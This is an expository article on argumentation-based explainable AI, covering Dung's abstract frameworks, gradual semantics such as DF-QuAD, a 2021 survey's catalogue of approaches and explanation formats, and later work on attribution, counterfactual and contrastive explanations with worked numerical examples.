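# Intrinsic, post-hoc and hybrid explanations built from argumentation frameworks

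## How a graph of arguments reaches a conclusion

Explainable AI research develops methods for telling people why a system produced a given output. One family of these methods presents the reasons as arguments for the output, against it, or against the objections to it, and uses an explicit rule to decide which arguments prevail. These methods come from computational argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI that represents information as conflicting arguments and supplies algorithms for resolving the conflicts. Researchers have applied them to film recommenders, classifiers, schedulers, planners and, more recently, large language models.

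Argumentation frameworks appeal partly because people already seem to explain themselves through arguments. *A Little of That Human Touch*, Rago's overview of the field, cites Mercier and Sperber, who hold that all human reasoning is argumentative, and Antaki and Leudar, who hold that most statements people make when explaining something are too. Rago grants that user studies still have to establish whether a machine's explanations benefit from this resemblance. The other part of the appeal is mathematical. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, the relations between them (attack, sometimes support) and a rule for evaluating them, called a semantics. Once someone has fixed these, the conclusion follows by calculation, which anyone can redo by hand if the graph is small enough.

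### Attack, defence and the last word

Dung (1995) sets out the basic theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* and sums it up with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." In the opening example, two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other's government does not recognise his. The second answers that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. So far neither has won. Then the first adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This defeats the second speaker's answer, so the first speaker has the last word and wins if the exchange stops there.

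Dung turns this into a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of them. The arguments have no inner structure. Whatever an argument is about, only its place in the graph counts. Two definitions then do most of the work:

- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- A set S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker.

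Dung's phrase for the second was "acceptable with respect to S". In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin prefer "defends", which is easier to remember. Any set, even the empty one, defends an argument that has no attackers, because there is no attack to answer.

F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. An extension is a set of arguments that a semantics accepts together, and the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. In the quarrel over recognition, the first round adds the charge of terrorism, which no argument attacks. The second round adds the first speaker's original complaint, because the charge attacks its only attacker. The third round adds nothing, so these two arguments form the grounded extension.

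A graph with five arguments, a to e, shows a little more. Let c attack b, let b attack a, and let d and e attack each other:

AR = {a, b, c, d, e}
attacks = {(c, b), (b, a), (d, e), (e, d)}

A dilemma from Toni (2014), *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, can illustrate the chain. On a walk, a friend offers you lasagna. Argument a is that you should take it, because it looks delicious. Argument b is that you probably have no fork and your hands are dirty. Argument c is that you may have a fork after all. A textbook example that Dung also uses can illustrate d and e. Argument d is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and argument e is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican.

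The calculation takes three steps:

1. F(∅) = {c}. Only c has no attackers, so c is the only argument that the empty set defends.
2. F({c}) = {a, c}. The one attacker of a is b, and c attacks b, so {c} defends a. It still defends c.
3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. Nothing new enters, and the procedure stops.

So the grounded extension is {a, c}. You may take the lasagna, but the graph leaves the question about Nixon undecided. Only d attacks e, so a set can defend d against e only if it already contains d. The procedure starts from the empty set, so it never adds d. The same holds for e, with the roles reversed.

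Baroni and colleagues describe the same procedure using labels, which show the three possible outcomes. The procedure first labels every argument without attackers "in" and every argument those attack "out". It then labels "in" any argument whose attackers are all out, labels "out" whatever that argument attacks, and repeats this step until it can add no more labels. The remaining arguments are undecided. Here c goes in, b goes out, a goes in, and d and e remain undecided. An accepted argument attacks b, so the graph contains a reason for rejecting it, whereas no accepted argument attacks d.

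### Why the cautious answer, and what it costs

Dung defined other kinds of extension besides the grounded one. A preferred extension is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and is not contained in a larger such set. The five-argument graph has two, {a, c, d} and {a, c, e}, one for each way of settling the Nixon question. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Both preferred extensions are stable here, but some graphs have no stable extension, such as one in which three arguments attack one another in a circle.

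The grounded extension is attractive for explanation because every framework has exactly one, so nobody needs to explain why the system chose it over another. It also takes little computation. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of explanations built from argumentation frameworks, point to two classification methods that rely on this.

The grounded extension also has the advantage that its defences are never circular. Baroni and colleagues show this by numbering the arguments. An accepted argument gets 1 if it has no attackers, and otherwise one more than the highest number among its rejected attackers. A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers. In the chain, c gets 1, b gets 2 and a gets 3. If someone accepts d and rejects e, each number would have to be one more than the other, which is impossible for finite numbers.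 In the grounded extension every number is finite, so every accepted argument traces back to unattacked arguments. One can therefore explain why a is accepted by tracing the graph back from a to its attacker b, and then to b's attacker c. Written out as a tree with a at the root, this is a dispute tree, a common format for these explanations.

A drawback of the grounded extension is that it sometimes omits an argument that would be accepted however the conflict was resolved. If we add two arguments to the graph, f and g, so that d and e both attack f and f attacks g, then accepting either d or e defeats f and leaves g accepted. Each preferred extension therefore contains g, but the grounded procedure leaves all four arguments undecided because it cannot resolve the conflict between d and e. Neither result is clearly wrong, since the two semantics define acceptance differently, so an explanation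 that shows somebody the graph without naming the semantics omits an important part of the reasoning.

Conclusions in such a framework are also provisional. Adding an unattacked argument against c would put c out, b in and a out. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic because extra information can remove conclusions as well as add them. Dung proved that several formalisms that looked quite different, including default logic and logic programming with negation, are special forms of the same theory. This matters for explanation because some systems with no explicit arguments therefore have an exact counterpart in a graph of attacks.

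### Support, base scores and gradual semantics

Many applications need more than attack. Good acting is a reason to recommend a film, but not because it rebuts an objection to the film. Bipolar frameworks therefore add a second relation, support. Support differs from defence, and Rago cites user studies by Polberg and Hunter in which people treated the two as distinct. The lasagna example shows why they would. The possibility of a fork (c) is not a reason to want lasagna (a). It matters only as a reply to the problem of eating without one (b), so if b is removed from the graph, c has no bearing on a.

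Many applications also need a degree of strength for each argument. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of arguments, attacks, supports and a function that gives each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1. The base score is an argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. It might come from votes on social media, the sentiment of film reviews or a language model's rating of the argument, as in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024). A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

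One gradual semantics recurs throughout this literature. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced it under the name DF-QuAD. It works in two stages. First it combines the attackers into one number and the supporters into another, using the same function for both:

combined(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

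If there are no attackers, or no supporters, the combined value on that side is 0. Write att for the combined attack, sup for the combined support and v₀ for the base score. The second stage moves the base score towards 0 or towards 1, depending on which side is stronger:

if att ≥ sup: strength = v₀ − v₀ × (att − sup)
if sup > att: strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (sup − att)

Take a claim with a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. Nothing attacks or supports these two, so they keep their base scores. The support exceeds the attack by 0.2, and the claim moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1:

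0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

Adding a second attacker at 0.5 raises the combined attack to 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, which equals the support, so the claim returns to 0.5. If the second attacker were at 0.75, the combined attack would be 0.9 and the claim would drop to 0.45.

In deeper graphs, the same calculation is repeated from the leaves upwards. If a new argument of strength 0.5 attacks the attacker in the earlier example of a claim with one supporter and one attacker, the attacker's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the claim's rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The new argument therefore defends the claim in a numerical sense.

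The extended abstract of the DF-QuAD paper gives a more complex example from engineering design, about how to control the ventilation in a room. Two arguments support a building management system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. Three arguments attack the point about elderly occupants, including one that the building's target market is young professionals. User control has one supporter, greater satisfaction, and one attacker, losses through negligence. With every base score at 0.5, Rago and colleagues report a strength of 0.765625 for the management system and 0.5 for user control. They used QuAD, the algorithm that DF-QuAD revises, but the formulas above give the same results. The three attacks reduce the strength of the point about elderly occupants to 0.0625, so nearly all of the remaining support for the management system comes from saving energy.

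DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free" QuAD) removes an abrupt jump in strength that could occur under QuAD. An option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0 under QuAD, and adding a single very weak supporter could then raise it to a much higher value. Rago and colleagues compare the two algorithms in engineering design and e-democracy and conclude that either may suit, depending on the case.

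### The same graph under two rules

Running DF-QuAD on the five-argument graph shows how much the choice of semantics matters. The original algorithm assumes a graph without cycles, and d and e form a cycle. However, *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, by Rago, Čyras and Toni, gives a version for graphs of any shape, with every base score fixed at 0.5. The formula then simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5 × (sup − att), and the strengths are the numbers that satisfy all the equations together. Since c has no attackers, its strength is 0.5. Then b gets 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a gets 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. For d and e, the only solution is one third each.

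| Argument | Grounded semantics | DF-QuAD strength, base scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| c | in | 0.5 |
| a | in | 0.375 |
| d | undecided | 0.333 |
| e | undecided | 0.333 |
| b | out | 0.25 |

The DF-QuAD scores follow the same order as the grounded labels, with accepted arguments first, then the undecided pair, then the rejected one, but the verdicts differ. Under the grounded semantics, c fully reverses b's effect on a. Under DF-QuAD, c restores only half of the score that a lost to b, so a ends below its base score. A system that accepts only arguments scoring above 0.5, the threshold Freedman and colleagues use for calling a claim true, would reject the lasagna.

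DF-QuAD is one of many gradual semantics. Most share its two-stage structure, which *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes as an aggregation function followed by an influence function. One semantics maps directly onto a common type of neural network. In graphs with cycles, the program repeats the two stages until the strengths settle. They may never settle, so the definition allows a final strength to be undefined.

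Researchers choose between semantics by comparing them on formal principles. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) proposes two new semantics and states several of these principles. Stability requires that an argument without attackers or supporters keep its base score. Weakening requires that an argument attacked more strongly than it is supported end below its base score. Monotonicity requires that one argument be at least as strong as another if it has no attackers the other lacks, has all of the other's supporters, and has a base score at least as high.

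These principles matter for explanation because readers of a graph will assume something like them. For example, they expect an extra attacker to weaken the argument it attacks. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD and QEM, the quadratic energy model, as two of the most popular gradual semantics, and notes that both satisfy monotonicity but only QEM satisfies its strict form. In DF-QuAD, an extra attacker can have no effect because of the product. Once a single attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is already 1, and further attackers change nothing. A reader could then see five objections in a graph when four of them made no difference to the result.

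### Arguments with an inside

So far, arguments have been bare nodes, and someone had to decide what the nodes are and which attack which. For this reason, Baroni and colleagues warn against treating the abstract theory as self-sufficient. Evaluating the graph is usually the second of three steps. Structured argumentation provides the first, which is to build the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge. The third is to identify which conclusions the accepted arguments establish.

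Assumption-based argumentation, or ABA, starts from rules, assumptions and a contrary for each assumption. An argument is a chain of rules that leads from assumptions to a claim, and it attacks another argument when its claim is the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. In one of Toni's versions of the lasagna case, "eating" is an assumption with the contrary "not eating", and a rule derives "not eating" from the assumptions "no fork" and "dirty hands". Defending "eating" therefore requires an argument for "fork" or for "clean hands". ABA normally evaluates arguments with extensions, but *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) applies numerical strengths to ABA.

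ASPIC+ separates strict rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible rules, whose premises only create a presumption. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) illustrates the difference with a witness, Jan, who reports having met John in Amsterdam on a morning when others saw John in London's Holland Park. One can attack an argument's uncertain premises, the conclusions of its defeasible rules, or the defeasible steps themselves, for instance by pointing out that Jan has a reason to lie. Preferences between arguments then determine which attacks succeed, and the arguments and successful attacks together form a Dung-style abstract framework.

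Defeasible logic programming (DeLP) also builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules. It goes back to work by Simari and Loui, which was under way when Dung's paper appeared (Caminada and Giacomin, 2014, *Introducing the Special Issue on 20 Years of Argument-Based Inference*). DeLP decides whether an argument stands using a dialectical tree, which resembles a dispute tree, and does not compute extensions.

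*Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka and Woltran, 2010) introduced the frameworks of that name, which again use nodes without internal structure but give each node its own acceptance condition. Dung's graphs are the special case in which each node is accepted exactly when none of its attackers is.

### From a graph to an explanation of a model

In this field, a model is any system whose output someone wants explained, such as a classifier, a recommender, a scheduler or a logic program. Rago's scheme uses a graph of arguments to explain a model in two steps. The first step extracts an argumentation framework from the model, which means deciding what the arguments stand for (input features, rules, groups of neurons) and when one argument counts as attacking or supporting another. The second step turns the framework into something a person can use, because the raw graph is seldom enough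 of an explanation. Mistakes in the first step reduce faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Even a clear and persuasive graph can describe a calculation that the model never performed.

Čyras and colleagues sort argumentation-based explanations by how the framework relates to the model. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model that itself works by argumentation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a framework that represents a non-argumentative model, and it is complete if the framework represents the model exactly or approximate if it does so only in part.

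Suppose argument a in the five-argument graph stands for "refuse this loan". If the lender's system is intrinsic, it uses the graph to make its decision. It refused the loan because a was in the grounded extension, and deleting c would change the decision. If the explanation is post-hoc and complete, the system decided in some other way, but a proof guarantees that the framework accepts a exactly when the system refuses. If the explanation is post-hoc and approximate, there is no such proof, so the system may still refuse the loan after c is deleted, and only a test on the system itself will show whether it does.

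The survey also describes the three-way division as "not crisp", and it is easy to construct a case that straddles it. For example, a language model could write the supporter and attacker from the worked example and score them 0.8 and 0.6, and DF-QuAD would then compute the claim's score of 0.6. A reader could check by hand how those scores lead to the verdict, but the graph doesn't record why the language model settled on 0.8.

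## What the 2021 survey found about categories, formalisms and formats

The division into intrinsic, complete and approximate explanations comes from a survey that Kristijonas Čyras, Antonio Rago, Emanuele Albini, Pietro Baroni and Francesca Toni published at the AI conference IJCAI in 2021. It contains two catalogues. One lists 24 approaches to explaining a model, sorted by kind of model and by these three categories. The other lists 21 works, sorted by the format of the explanation, on explaining why an argumentation framework accepts or rejects an argument, or why an agent using one acts as it does. Three works appear in both.

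Čyras and colleagues considered only explanations that come from a framework with a semantics. This rule excludes informal arguments and popular methods such as SHAP, which gives each input of a classifier a positive or negative score for its effect on the output. They regard SHAP as argumentative in spirit because it identifies reasons for and against an output, but its reasons do not attack one another. They left application domains to another survey. They call their selection within these limits "representative" but give no further criteria for it, so the counts below describe the works they chose and only roughly reflect the field.

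### The 24 approaches

The table gives the number of approaches in each category, with the formalisms they use.

| Kind of model | Intrinsic | Complete post-hoc | Approximate post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | 3 (DeLP twice, QBAF) | none | 2 (tripolar, bipolar) |
| Classifiers | 2 (Dung-style twice) | none | 2 (Dung-style, generalised) |
| Probabilistic methods | none | 1 (QBAF) | 1 (support only) |
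| Decision models | 2 (Dung-style twice) | 2 (ABA twice) | none |
| Knowledge-based systems | 1 (Dung-style with ASPIC+) | 1 (Dung-style) | none |
| Planners and schedulers | 1 (ASPIC+) | 2 (ABA, Dung-style) | 1 (ASPIC+) |
| Logic programs | none | 3 (Dung-style, ABA, abstract dialectical) | none |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Nine of the 24 use Dung's graphs of attacks, mostly with a method for building the arguments from past cases, logical deductions or the rules of a logic program. Among the rarer formalisms, a tripolar framework adds a third relation, which pushes an argument's strength towards a neutral value. A generalised framework allows any number of relations, and a support-only framework is a bipolar one without attacks.

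Most complete translations are of models that already consist of rules or constraints. Eight of the nine explain logic programs, planners, schedulers, decision models or a knowledge base. The ninth explains PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them, which Albini and colleagues translated into a QBAF. A scheduler, for example, suits complete translation because its output is a set of job assignments that must fit together, as the arguments in an extension must. If each possible assignment becomes an argument and each scheduling constraint becomes an attack, it can be proved that good schedules correspond one-to-one with extensions. Seven of the nine translations use attacks alone, and all four uses of ABA in the table are complete translations.

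No complete translation in the table covers a classifier or a recommender. Five of the six approximate ones explain learned or statistical models: two recommenders, two classifiers that use neural networks, and a Bayesian network, which links variables by conditional probabilities. The sixth, which Čyras and colleagues call preliminary, explains plans. The six use different formalisms, four of which allow support. That fits the models, since a statistical model usually weighs evidence on both sides and seldom lets one piece of evidence cancel another.

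The empty cells do not mean that a classifier cannot be translated exactly. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) turn a trained neural classifier into a QBAF with one argument per neuron, using a correspondence that Potyka published in the same year as the survey. However, people may not be able to read the resulting graph.

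The table also has no column for hybrids, which blend the three categories, although Čyras and colleagues concede that some of the approaches may be hybrids. Two systems listed as intrinsic are good candidates, because that label describes their last step better than the whole system. In Cocarascu, Rago and Toni's system for aggregating film reviews, a QBAF does the aggregating, but natural-language processing first extracts that QBAF from the reviews without using argumentation. Rodríguez and colleagues' educational recommender uses DeLP to arbitrate between several techniques for generating recommendations.

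### How far to trust the catalogue

This catalogue is good evidence that researchers have built such systems for many kinds of model. Čyras and colleagues did not compare the systems' accuracy, faithfulness or effect on users, so the catalogue does not show whether they work well.

Ten of the 24 approaches share at least one author with the survey, and Toni is a co-author of all ten. The overlap is largest for recommenders and classifiers, at six out of nine, and much smaller in the catalogue of formats, at four out of 21. Such overlap is common in a small field, and one advantage is that people rarely misdescribe their own systems by accident. But for seven of the fifteen post-hoc approaches, someone who helped build the system also helped decide whether to call it complete or approximate.

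The survey's age is a more serious limitation, because 17 of its 24 works date from 2018 to 2021, when the field had only just begun to grow. Only two of the 24 explain neural networks. None uses a large language model to write or score arguments, as Freedman and colleagues later did, so the survey cannot show where such systems belong.

*Argumentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, covers the application domains that Čyras and colleagues left out. It sorts systems by task (making a decision, justifying one, explaining through dialogue, classifying arguments) and by domain, including law, medicine, robotics and security. It is the better guide to who uses argumentation and for what. In security, for instance, it describes how Nunes and colleagues used defeasible logic programming to argue about who had carried out a cyber-attack. On data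 from a hacking competition, their method shortened the list of suspects an analyst had to consider, and combining it with a classifier improved attribution.

Sorting by domain, however, does not distinguish systems that reason with an argument graph from systems that a graph only describes, or exact descriptions from partial ones. Under machine learning, Vassiliades and colleagues discuss both a 2005 algorithm that turns argument graphs into neural networks and a classifier in which a neural network selects features and an argument graph then decides which mushrooms are poisonous. They also state that argumentation makes a system friendlier and more trustworthy, but this claim needs testing with users. They name commonsense knowledge and causality as gaps. On causality, they found little beyond one work on planning, which Čyras and colleagues call preliminary.

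### Six formats on one graph

Once the graph is built, someone must still choose what to show the reader. The survey's second catalogue lists formats for this, and the five-argument graph can illustrate all of them. In that graph, c attacks b, b attacks a, and d and e attack each other. Suppose someone asks why a, the advice to take the lasagna, is accepted under the grounded semantics.

A sub-graph explanation shows only the part of the graph that is relevant to the question. Formally, it is a part of the graph that contains a and has a chosen property, such as being a tree rooted in a that alternates between attackers and defenders and ends in unattacked arguments. With that property, the explanation is the chain from c through b to a, without the two arguments about Nixon. Other properties yield paths, branches or cycles. If the question were why d remains undecided, the useful sub-graph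 would be the loop between d and e.

A dispute tree is a sub-graph explanation in which each argument belongs to a player. The proponent puts forward argument a, the opponent attacks with b, and the proponent answers with c. In a bigger graph, the opponent may use every available attack, while the proponent needs only one reply to each. A tree for d would never end, because the opponent would keep answering d with e and the proponent would keep answering e with d. The grounded semantics requires a finite tree, so d has no dispute tree under it.

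The tree can also be presented as a dialogue. The proponent recommends the lasagna, the opponent objects that there is probably no fork, and the proponent replies that there may be one after all. The opponent has no reply left and loses. The dialogue has the same content as the tree, but the reader receives one argument at a time.

An extension can serve as an explanation by itself. Here it is {a, c}, from which the reader can see that c matters, but not that it matters because it defeats b. Extensions can also contain irrelevant arguments. The set {a, c, e} is free of conflict and defends all its members, yet e has nothing to do with lasagna. Fan and Toni avoid this with "related admissible" sets, in which all the other members must help to defend the argument being explained. For a, the only such set in this graph is {a, c}.

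A change explanation identifies something in the graph that the verdict depends on. Without c, or without the attack from c on b, the semantics would reject a. The explanation depends on which changes are permitted. If one may only add arguments, one would have to add an attacker of c, or an attacker of a that nothing in the graph attacks. Since the survey, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024) have developed this format in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, which also covers semifactuals, large changes that leave the outcome the same. For example, a would still be accepted even if both arguments about Nixon were removed.

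The remaining format displays the internal structure of an argument, so it needs structured argumentation. The ABA version of the lasagna dilemma shows that c attacks b's assumption about the fork, not the one about dirty hands. In the abstract graph, an attack on either assumption would appear as the same arrow.

Dialogue is the most common format, used in eight of the 21 works. Sub-graphs, extensions and changes appear in four works each, dispute trees in three and internal structure in one. These counts add up to 24 because three works use two formats. Dialogue is especially common in work on agents, where four of the seven works use it.

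Čyras and colleagues single out dispute trees for their mathematical guarantees. They name three properties that researchers have often proved for them:

- Existence: there is a tree to show.
- Correctness: the tree does establish the status of the argument.
- Relevance: every argument in the tree plays a part in the result.

In the example, the tree for a exists, its last unanswered argument belongs to the proponent, and it omits d and e. A dialogue that follows the tree step by step should have the same properties, but one designed independently needs its own proof. All three properties concern how well the explanation fits the graph, so they don't show whether the graph fits the model.

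None of these formats is yet ready to show to a customer or patient. Čyras and colleagues note that turning them into presentable text, pictures or conversation often takes much more work.

### What the 2021 roadmap asked for

The survey ends with a list of gaps. Researchers had studied the properties of argumentation frameworks thoroughly, but had paid far less attention to the properties of explanations drawn from them. The main exceptions were proofs that a translation matches its model and a few studies of whether people find the explanations tractable or trustworthy. Čyras and colleagues expected that researchers would need experiments with human users to study some properties.

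Čyras and colleagues also asked for a more systematic account of how much computation argumentative explanations require in general. A post-hoc method must first extract a framework from the model and then extract an explanation from the framework. Intrinsic methods skip the first step, and for the two classifiers that use the grounded extension, a program can also extract the dispute trees efficiently.

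The 2021 survey described machine learning as the most obvious gap in applications, because it created the strongest demand for explanations but argumentation had been applied to it "only sparingly". The survey also proposed links to counterfactual explanations, which describe how the inputs would have to differ for the output to differ, with the change format as a starting point. Much of the later work on QBAFs addresses the gaps in properties and counterfactuals.

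### Attribution scores

None of the 21 works on formats uses a framework with base scores. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023) observed in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that gradual semantics were widely used but that hardly anyone had explained their results. They reproduce a QBAF for detecting fraud in online shopping that has far too many arguments for anyone to trace the influences by eye. A dispute tree would not help much, since it ignores the base scores.

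Their remedy borrows from methods like SHAP. An attribution score measures how much one argument helps (positive) or hurts (negative) another, called the topic argument. Unlike SHAP, which scores only a model's inputs, this method can score any argument in the graph, including those in the middle.

The simplest score comes from removal. Take the claim from the previous section, with a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8, an attacker at 0.6 and a final strength of 0.6 under DF-QuAD. Without the attacker, the claim would reach

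0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.9

so the attacker's removal score is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Without the supporter the claim would drop to 0.2, which gives the supporter +0.4. The two scores add up to 0.1, exactly the distance the claim has moved from its base score.

This sum no longer holds once arguments overlap. A second attacker at 0.5 brings the claim back to 0.5. Removing either attacker now makes a smaller difference because the other still weakens the claim. Two other scores treat the overlap differently. The Shapley score, from game theory, adds the arguments one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each makes. The gradient score measures how fast the claim's strength changes when an argument's base score changes slightly.

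| Argument | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter at 0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Attacker at 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.225 | −0.25 |
| Attacker at 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.175 | −0.2 |
| Sum | +0.15 | 0 | +0.05 |

The claim has ended where it began, at 0.5, and only the Shapley scores add up to zero. The sum of the removal scores would suggest that the arguments had on balance helped the claim. The problem is clearer in an extreme case where two attackers each have a strength of 1 and the claim has no supporter. The claim's strength is then 0, and removing one attacker or slightly changing its strength makes no difference. Both attackers therefore get a removal score and a gradient score of 0, even though together they have lowered the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0. Their Shapley scores are −0.25 each.

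Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, turned such observations into principles and checked them for five gradual semantics on graphs without cycles. They examined the three scores above and a variant of removal that first cuts the attacks and supports an argument receives, so that it gets no credit for help from others. All four scores give zero to an argument with no path to the topic. Beyond that they divide the field between them:

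- Only Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the topic's base score and its final strength.
- Only removal scores always match what happens when somebody deletes the argument.
- Only gradient scores always match what happens when somebody slightly changes the argument's base score.

Kampik and colleagues call the last of these principles local faithfulness. It concerns only the fit between a score and the graph, so it is narrower than faithfulness to the model.

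No score could satisfy all of these principles at once, because they can contradict each other. Kampik and colleagues show this with a claim that has one supporter and two attackers. All three have a base score of 0 and are supported by a further argument, e, with base score x. Each of the three then has strength x, and under DF-QuAD the claim has strength 0.5 − 0.5 × (x − x²). At x = 0.6 this is 0.38. Deleting e would raise the claim to 0.5, so e seems to count against it. But raising e to 0.7 also raises the claim, to 0.395, so e seems to count in its favour. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is about the effect of removing e and the second is about the effect of increasing its base score. If an explanation prints a single number beside e without naming the score, the reader can't tell which effect it measures.

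The problem arises because e reaches the claim by several routes. Yin and colleagues proved that when an argument has only one route to the claim, its gradient score under DF-QuAD is never negative if the route contains an even number of attacks, and never positive if the number is odd. In the five-argument graph with base scores of 0.5, the attacker b gets −0.25 towards a, the defender c gets +0.25, and d and e get 0. The attacker's and defender's scores are equal in size, although a ends below its base score.

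Other researchers score relations or groups of arguments. *Explaining Arguments' Strength* gives Shapley scores to individual attacks and supports, and *Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) scores both arguments and relations. Relation scores suit an argument like e above, whose routes have opposing effects. Group scores suit the two attackers of strength 1, since removing both at once does show the damage they do. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) develops group scores for QBAFs, and *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) does so for graphs with attacks only, by weighing routes with an even number of attacks against routes with an odd number.

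Older formats are still in use. Čyras, Kampik and Weng (2022), in *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation*, use attribution scores to decide which arguments belong to the proponent and which to the opponent. The resulting tree is meant to establish whether the topic's strength rises or falls. This is less informative than the exact value but easier to follow.

### Counterfactuals and contrasts

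A score assigns credit and blame but does not show how to get a different result. *CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) illustrates this with a loan application. The argument for approval has a base score of 0.5, and the bank lends if its final strength is at least 0.5. A high salary (0.3) supports approval, but a high risk of layoffs (0.7) attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score (0.6) attacks approval, and a history of late payments (0.4) supports the credit argument. Under DF-QuAD, the salary argument falls to 0.09 and the credit argument rises to 0.76, so approval ends at 0.165 and the bank refuses the loan.

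The Shapley scores are +0.0975 for the salary, −0.34 for the credit score, −0.0525 for the layoffs and −0.04 for the late payments. (The paper swaps the last two.) In this graph, repairing the credit score alone would not get the loan, although an applicant would naturally conclude from these scores that it would. Even with a base score of 0, the credit argument would get a strength of 0.4 from the late payments, and approval would reach only 0.345. Raising the salary alone also fails, because the risk of layoffs caps the salary argument at 0.3, and no other change to a single base score works either. Changing two base scores can work. For example, lowering the late payments to 0 and the credit argument to 0.09 puts approval at exactly 0.5.

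A counterfactual explanation of a QBAF is a new set of base scores that gives the topic argument a desired strength. One can always set the topic argument's base score to that strength and every other base score to 0, but the result is usually useless. It would tell a loan applicant only that the bank would approve the loan if it already favoured approval and ignored everything else. Yin and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that looks for small changes. It works out which way to move each argument's base score and which scores to move most, and repeats this until the topic argument reaches the desired strength. They tested the algorithm's speed and reliability on randomly generated QBAFs, but not whether a borrower could act on its advice.

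*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* generalises the problem in two ways. The target is an ordering, such as "approve" ending above "reject", and the user specifies which arguments may change. For example, an applicant can pay bills on time but may have no influence over layoffs, so the search should not change the argument about layoffs. With such restrictions, a solution may not exist. The paper's heuristic search often found one in small layered graphs, the kind that typical applications use, but outside some special cases a failed search does not prove that no solution exists. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) explains why an update reversed the order of two arguments. It identifies which of the changes were sufficient to cause the reversal, which were necessary, and which would restore the old order if undone.

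The newest of these formats compares two arguments within one unchanged graph. In their 2026 paper, Yin and colleagues observe that people who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?". If a classifier decides that an animal is a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants, only the stripes explain why it isn't a horse, and only the diet explains why it isn't a tiger. Their contrastive score is an argument's score towards P minus its score towards Q. They prove that, under a few mild conditions, subtraction is the only way to derive such a score from the two separate ones.

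They tried it on a neural network with a known bias. From COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with risk ratings, they took 5,278 African-American and white defendants and raised the rating of about 70 per cent of the African-American defendants in the low and medium categories by one level. They trained a small network on the altered data and translated it into a QBAF. The network rated one African-American defendant "medium" but would have rated a white defendant with the same record "low". In the ordinary gradient scores for "medium", race came last of the eight inputs, at −0.0175. In the scores for "medium rather than low", which subtract the scores for "low" from those for "medium", it came first, at +0.2764. Race hardly affected the "medium" result but had a score of about −0.29 for "low", which an explanation of "medium" alone would leave out.

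Yin and colleagues picked 141 defendants whose rating dropped from medium to low when the researchers changed only their race. For these defendants, the average rank of race among the eight inputs improved from 5.16 to 2.62. Race was decisive in every case they picked, so an ideal score might have ranked it first throughout. A likely reason for the shortfall is that a gradient measures the effect of a small change, whereas changing a defendant's recorded race is a jump from one value to another.

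## The case for intrinsic explanation: models that reason by argument

Attribution scores, counterfactuals and contrasts drawn from an argumentation graph are only as accurate as the graph's description of the model. Supporters of intrinsic explanation avoid this problem by using models that evaluate the graph to make their decisions. They argue that an explanation that reproduces the steps of this evaluation cannot misreport the model, because the model performs no other calculation.

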